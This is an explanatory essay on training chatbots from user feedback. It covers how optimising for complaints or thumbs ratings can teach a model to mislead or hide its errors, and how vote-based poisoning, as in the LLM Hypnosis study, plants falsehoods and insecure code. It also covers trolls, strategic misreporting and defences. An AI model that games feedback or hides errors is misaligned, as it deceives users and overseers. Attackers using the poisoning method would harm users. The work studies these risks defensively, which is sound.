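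That reply is partly convincing for the reward model but not very convincing for the policy, because nobody would deliberately train a chatbot to answer questions about a text it can't read. The experiment is therefore now weak evidence about ordinary training with paid raters, but it is better evidence about what happens when a model often can't find the right answer and its judges can't recognise one. Users who ask about law or medicine may well be unable to recognise a right answer. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say this has already happened in products that optimised for user feedback.

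### Are real users harder to fool than benchmarks?

Cursor's reply to these worries is that people trying to get work done are unforgiving. Jackson and colleagues argue that if the reward captures what users want, raising it makes the model better by definition. The argument depends entirely on that condition. Users waiting for working code probably weren't fooled by broken tool calls, but that information was lost between the user and the reward, and live users can't prevent that.

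Users notice things that benchmarks miss. Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*, a profile of its customer Cursor, describes how Cursor's evaluation team saw public benchmark scores diverge from developers' reactions and built its own test, CursorBench, in response. Real requests are often vague, so a model that has learned to do well on clearly worded test questions can still annoy people who paste in an error message and write "fix".

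The reply holds best for errors that users discover quickly, can recognise as errors, and dislike. Code that won't run meets all three conditions. A false booking confirmation fails the first, because the traveller may not find out until they reach the airport, long after giving a thumbs-up. Composer usually gets its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. If a type of bug takes five days on average to surface, and is equally likely to surface at any hour, less than 1% of those bugs will surface in the first hour. Jackson and colleagues expect longer tasks to produce rarer but clearer feedback, since the user will judge a finished result. That would help with bugs that show up in a finished program, but less with a security hole that nobody finds for a year.

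Even experts can miss small losses spread over a long time. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Cursor makes developers less effective?* describes a study by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, in which developers using AI spent less time coding but took longer overall, because they had to prompt it, wait and review its work. They greatly overestimated how useful it was, even after many hours of use. Those tools are long out of date, but a complaint button would not have revealed this mistake.

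Sometimes users see what a response does and like it. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) looked at thumbs ratings of real chatbot conversations, including ones that risked disempowering the user, for example by weakening their own judgement. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. The comparison includes only people who pressed a button, so some unhappy users may have said nothing. Either way, a model trained on those ratings would learn to have more such conversations.

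### Defences

Cursor's first fix applies widely. Developers should keep every request in the data and count it as a failure if the model didn't produce what the user asked for. This differs from counting silence as failure, which was Meta's mistake with hearts, because a developer can usually see from the log that a task is unfinished but can't see why a user said nothing.

Clarifying questions need more care, because some are worth asking. A developer could give each question the reward that the conversation eventually receives. In the earlier example, a question that raises an edit's chance of survival from 40% to 80% would then be worth 0.6, and a pointless one would be worth −0.2, the same as editing straight away. A small penalty for the delay would make the pointless question worth less than editing straight away.

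The developer also has to measure *t* again on each new model, by auditing responses that drew no complaint. In the opening example, 17% of these silent responses are bad if the model has fewer errors, and 29% if its errors are harder to notice. An audit of 200 silent responses has a margin of about six points, which is enough to tell the two cases apart. At ten minutes per response, the audit takes 33 hours of expert time, which is reasonable once a month but not for a model that changes every five hours. The auditors also need more time than users have, or more information, such as the tool logs, because otherwise they may miss the same errors that users miss.

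Measures that play no part in the reward are cheaper, and developers can run them on every version. The best ones often just count how often the model edits, asks a question, refuses or issues a broken command. The edit rate revealed Composer's habit of asking questions. Cursor also runs CursorBench before each release. According to the research group Epoch AI, it scores correctness on unclear, multi-file tasks from real Cursor sessions. A held-out test loses some of its value each time a developer uses it to choose between versions, though much more slowly than if it were part of the reward. It must also cover the situations in which the model misbehaves. Public tests missed the targeting in Williams and colleagues' experiment because they didn't include the cues that triggered it.

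Limiting drift from the starting model helps if improvements are easier to find than tricks. Suppose the starting model answers in its usual way 90% of the time, with the 30% error rate and 20% reporting rate from before. Another 9% of the time it answers more carefully (20% errors, 20% reporting), and the remaining 1% of the time it answers in a way that hides errors (30% errors, 5% reporting). With a drift penalty β, the best policy gives each type of answer a share proportional to its starting share times $e^{\text{reward}/\beta}$.

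| | Usual | Careful | Hides errors | Complaints | Bad answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 90% | 9% | 1% | 5.8% | 29.1% |
| β = 0.02 | 73% | 20% | 8% | 5.3% | 28.0% |
| β = 0.01 | 37% | 27% | 37% | 3.8% | 27.3% |
| β = 0.005 | 1% | 6% | 93% | 1.7% | 29.4% |

As the penalty weakens, complaints keep falling, but the share of bad answers falls and then rises above its starting level. A developer who watches only complaints can't tell when to stop weakening the penalty. A limit on average drift does little to prevent targeting, because even a drastic change in 2% of conversations adds little to the average.

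Frequent updates can make the limit useless. If the developer penalises each new version only for drifting from the previous one, four updates at β = 0.02 lead to the same policy as one at β = 0.005. With an update every five hours, that takes less than a day. It is safer to measure drift from a fixed version and replace that version only after auditing its successor.

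## Whose complaints shape the model, and can users exploit that?

Suppose 10% of a chatbot's users complain about 10% of the responses they get, and the other 90% complain about 0.5%. If 1,000 users each receive one response, on average the 100 frequent complainers send 10 complaints and the other 900 users send 4.5. A tenth of the users therefore send 69% of the complaints.

Whether this distorts the reward model depends on why they complain more. Two explanations fit the log equally well, assuming no false complaints:

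| | Frequent complainers: bad responses | Frequent complainers: reporting rate | Everyone else: bad responses | Everyone else: reporting rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They are readier to complain | 20% | 50% | 20% | 2.5% |
| They get worse answers | 20% | 50% | 1% | 50% |

A group of users might file 69% of the complaints because they are more willing to complain or because they get worse answers. In the first case, they receive a tenth of the bad responses and have far too much influence. In the second, they receive 69% of the bad responses, which matches their share of the complaints. A developer who assumed they were more willing to complain would count each of their complaints twice and everyone else's 40 times. If they were in fact getting worse answers, this correction would make the two groups look equally dissatisfied and hide the problem.

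Cities face the same ambiguity when one neighbourhood reports more fallen trees than another. For a reward model, auditing the responses that quiet users didn't complain about would resolve the ambiguity, since about 20% would be bad under the first explanation and 0.5% under the second.

Some users' greater readiness to complain does little harm if everyone wants the same things, but it can skew the reward model if preferences differ. Suppose short answers disappoint 10% of frequent complainers and 30% of everyone else, while long answers disappoint 30% of frequent complainers and 10% of everyone else. With the reporting rates in the table's first row, users complain about 1.2% of short answers and 1.7% of long ones. The reward model will therefore score short answers higher, although they disappoint 28% of all users and long ones only 12%.

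### Who gives feedback

Public data on who gives feedback is scarce. *Constraining Participation* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024) provides the most detailed data, from a May 2023 survey of 526 ChatGPT users. Daily users were more likely than others to have pressed thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and people with earlier experience of AI tools were more likely to have written comments. Both associations were weak (0.17 and 0.15, on a scale from 0 for none to 1 for perfect). The likelihood of writing comments also varied somewhat by region, but use of the thumbs did not differ significantly by region, age or gender.

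The survey respondents were early adopters, mostly young and male, with over half in Europe and only nine people in Asia. The paid recruits had to be fluent in English, so the survey provides little evidence about language. It also targeted people who had given feedback, so it can't measure how common giving feedback is. Cooper and Zafiroglu note that figures on how many ChatGPT users give feedback, and who they are, aren't freely available.

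The survey asked 78 people who had given no feedback why they hadn't. Of these, 27 didn't know they could, 21 lacked the time or interest, and only 17 said they were satisfied and saw no need. Inexperienced users may be especially unlikely to know. Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 chatbot users for *Feedback by Design*, five of whom had little experience with complex tasks. All five tended to give up on a bad conversation because they didn't know they could give feedback, and one said that ChatGPT "never asked me to". Five people is a tiny sample, but the explanation is plausible. Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026) studied feedback tools in 32 AI products for *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* and found that the tools were often hard to discover.

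Ratings can also come from a small part of the user base. In *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), 372 software developers sent about 36,000 messages to a coding assistant but rated only about 200 responses, in about 120 conversations. Even if each of those conversations had a different user, two-thirds of the developers rated nothing.

The people who rate aren't necessarily the most committed users. *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (2026) found that people who clicked links in a report were more likely to return than people who gave a thumbs-up. The conversations they rate may also be atypical. *Who's in Charge?* warns that ratings of Anthropic's Claude may overrepresent conversations that went very well or very badly.

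None of these studies compares how often each group complains with the quality of the answers it received, so we can't tell whether groups that complain often are more willing to complain or get worse answers. There is particularly little evidence on language and country.

### Helpers and trolls

Some users mislead a chatbot on purpose. Meta had this problem with BlenderBot 3, which it opened to the public in 2022. Paid reviewers judged 31% of users' messages to be poor quality, and 42% of those to be rude or inappropriate. In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) looked for ways to learn from the helpful users while ignoring the trolls.

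The experiments mostly used simulated users, who labelled messages as safe or unsafe. A classifier trained on honest labels had an error rate of 4%. When half the users were trolls who gave the wrong label 80% of the time, the error rate rose to 31%.

Their most successful filter trains a model on part of the data and uses it to predict the labels in the rest. If a user's labels disagree with the predictions too often, the filter discards everything from that user. For the remaining users, it discards only the individual labels that disagree. This cut the error rate to 12%, compared with 19% for a filter that ignored who had supplied each label. Removing every incorrect label and no others, which is possible only in a simulation, gave an error rate of 8%.

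No filter worked against trolls who submitted only subtly offensive messages and marked them all as safe. The error rate was 21% without a filter and between 21% and 38% with one. This is probably because the data had no correctly labelled messages of this kind, so a model trained on it had no evidence that the trolls' labels were wrong.

Filtering also removes good data. With the ordinary trolls, only 54% of the labels the best filter discarded were ones it was supposed to catch. When there were no trolls, the filter raised the error rate from 4% to 5%.

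Ju and colleagues also tested 527 real messages from BlenderBot 3 conversations. Taking a user's other messages into account again made it easier to spot bad ones, but the test covered rude or nonsensical messages, not dishonest ratings. They left out users who give no label, and say it is unclear whether a developer should treat their silence as approval or ignore it.

### Changing a model with votes

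Trolls who mislabel everything damage the model generally, but a more careful user might try to teach it one particular falsehood. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested whether an ordinary user could do this just by writing prompts and voting on the answers. The attacker can't edit the answers or the training data, but can write prompts that sometimes produce the falsehood and vote for it when it appears.

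The researchers mixed 200 malicious votes with 1,800 ordinary ones and trained Zephyr-7B, a small open model, with KTO, the method described earlier that learns from separate good and bad labels. They then asked the model questions with two possible answers, one true and one false. With the more effective version of the attack, the share of false answers about an invented animal rose from 5% to 65%. For fake financial news, it rose from 34% to 81%. The model's general knowledge scores hardly changed, so a routine benchmark would not have revealed the attack.

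Adding honest votes gave little protection. With 100 malicious votes among 10,000 honest ones, the model still chose the fake news 73% of the time. Hillel and colleagues suggest this is because the malicious votes all push the model in the same direction, while the honest votes are about other things and don't counteract them. The number of malicious votes therefore mattered more than their share. The experiment didn't test much larger datasets, but if the same is true there, having millions of honest users protects a model less than one might expect.

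The attack was much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. With training sets of up to 5,000 votes, the invented animal and the fake news didn't appear in its open-ended answers, even when 40% of the votes were malicious. In a preliminary run with 5,000 malicious votes out of 10,000, false content appeared in 16% of answers. With insecure code, however, 200 malicious votes were enough to make the model use an unsafe setting in 60% of its programs. Hillel and colleagues think it is easier to make a model prefer something it already knows how to do than to teach it a new fact.

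DPO, which trains on pairs of answers, also had smaller effects, with false content in 5% of open-ended answers. And companies may filter votes in ways the researchers couldn't examine. The experiment is good evidence that votes can change more than a model's tone, but weak evidence that one person could plant a false story in a leading chatbot today.

Collecting only complaints wouldn't necessarily prevent such attacks. If silence counts as approval, an attacker can still approve a false answer by not complaining about it.

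### What a user gains by exaggerating

Users can also gain influence by overstating what they dislike, without spreading falsehoods. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) analyses this with a simple example, adapted here to a chatbot. Anna cares only about brevity and Ben cares only about examples. The chatbot can give a balanced answer or a terse one, and the developer picks whichever has the higher total value to the two of them.

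| | Balanced answer | Terse answer |
|---|---|---|
| Value to Anna | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Value to Ben | 0.5 | 0 |
| Total if both are honest | 1 | 0.75 |
| Value Anna reports if she pretends to dislike examples | 0 | 0.75 |
| Total if Anna exaggerates | 0.5 | 0.75 |

Anna doesn't mind examples, but by complaining about them she gets the terse answer and raises her value from 0.5 to 0.75, while Ben's falls from 0.5 to zero. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, a single person who misreports can make the result almost arbitrarily bad for the group.

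A method is *strategyproof* if nobody can do better by misreporting, whatever the others do. The paper proves that any strategyproof method can, in the worst case, achieve only 1/*k* of the best possible total value, where *k* is the number of people giving feedback. The proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. With three or more options, a strategyproof voting rule must either always follow one fixed voter or never choose some of the options. A method that always follows one of ten people may please that person and disappoint the other nine.

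That is a worst case, and a developer can do better by making assumptions about what people want. Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that each person's reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as brevity and examples, and that the model can adjust every feature independently. Their method estimates each person's weights and takes the median for each feature. To allow for estimation error, it uses the least favourable values that fit the data.

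Suppose five users' true weights on examples are 4, 3, 2, 1 and −1. The mean is 1.8 and the median is 2, so either would lead the model to include examples. If the last user claims a weight of −20, the mean drops to −2 and a model using it would leave examples out, but the median is still 2.

The median resists exaggeration because it ignores how strongly people feel, but its main drawback is that it ignores sincere strong feelings too. For example, if 80% of a product's users slightly like emojis (a weight of 1) and 20% strongly dislike them (−10) because their screen readers read out the name of every emoji, the mean weight is −1.2 and the median is 1. Using the mean would remove the emojis, while using the median would keep them.

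It also needs a lot of data from each person. Halving the guaranteed limit on what someone can gain by misreporting takes four times as many comparisons from that person. If the number of people doubles, each must supply four times as many comparisons to keep the limit on one source of error from growing. This might be feasible for a small panel of paid raters, but not for users who complain twice a year.

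### Defences and the minorities they affect

A good defence should stop an attacker without silencing a minority with a real complaint. Suppose an update ruins a chatbot's answers in Zulu, and 200 Zulu speakers send 300 complaints, with no one sending more than two. In the same month, one attacker uses ten accounts to cast 300 votes for a false claim.

The simplest defence is to cap the number of votes counted per user. A cap of three a month keeps all the Zulu speakers' complaints and cuts the attacker's votes to 30. Hillel and colleagues' results support a cap, since they suggest that removing malicious votes helps more than adding honest ones. The attacker could get around the limit by opening 90 more accounts, so a cap works best when accounts are hard to create.

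Caps reduce the influence of people who have a lot to complain about. In the example that opened this section, if each user receives 50 responses a month and only one complaint per user counts, the frequent complainers' share falls from 69% to 33%. That is an improvement if they are just more willing to complain, but if they get worse answers, it hides much of the difference in answer quality. A cap on repeated votes about the same claim or fault would be fairer, since a user with ten different problems could still report all ten.

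If a developer gives more weight to users with a good track record, the effect depends on how the developer measures that record. The filters that Ju and colleagues tested compare each user's labels with the predictions of a model trained on other people's labels. If few of those people write Zulu, the model may predict that the broken answers are fine, and the filter may treat 200 accurate complainants as trolls. Comparing past complaints with expert judgements avoids this problem, but most users complain too rarely to have much of a record. A patient attacker could also build up a good record before attacking.

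Requiring agreement across different groups is the most dangerous option for minorities. If a complaint counts only when speakers of several languages make it, the attacker fails unless the accounts appear to belong to different groups, but the Zulu speakers' complaints don't count either, because nobody else sees the fault. Averages can also hide what minority groups prefer, as they did in a study of 1,500 people from 75 countries that Frik and colleagues cite. A developer can reasonably trust a complaint more when different groups agree on it, but shouldn't dismiss one because only a single group makes it. A sudden rise in complaints from one group is a good reason to look at the answers that group received.

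Expert checks are the best way to tell the attacker from the Zulu speakers, because an expert can tell whether a claim is false or an answer is garbled, however many people vote. They are less useful for matters of taste, such as whether Anna really minds examples. They are also expensive, and random checks can miss a small attack. If the 300 malicious votes are 1% of all feedback, a random check of 200 votes will find two on average, and none 13% of the time.

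Developers can make better use of expert reviewers by having them check sudden clusters of similar votes first. The false claim and the Zulu complaints would both produce such clusters. Reviewers, at least one of whom would have to read Zulu, could then reject the false claim and act on the complaints.
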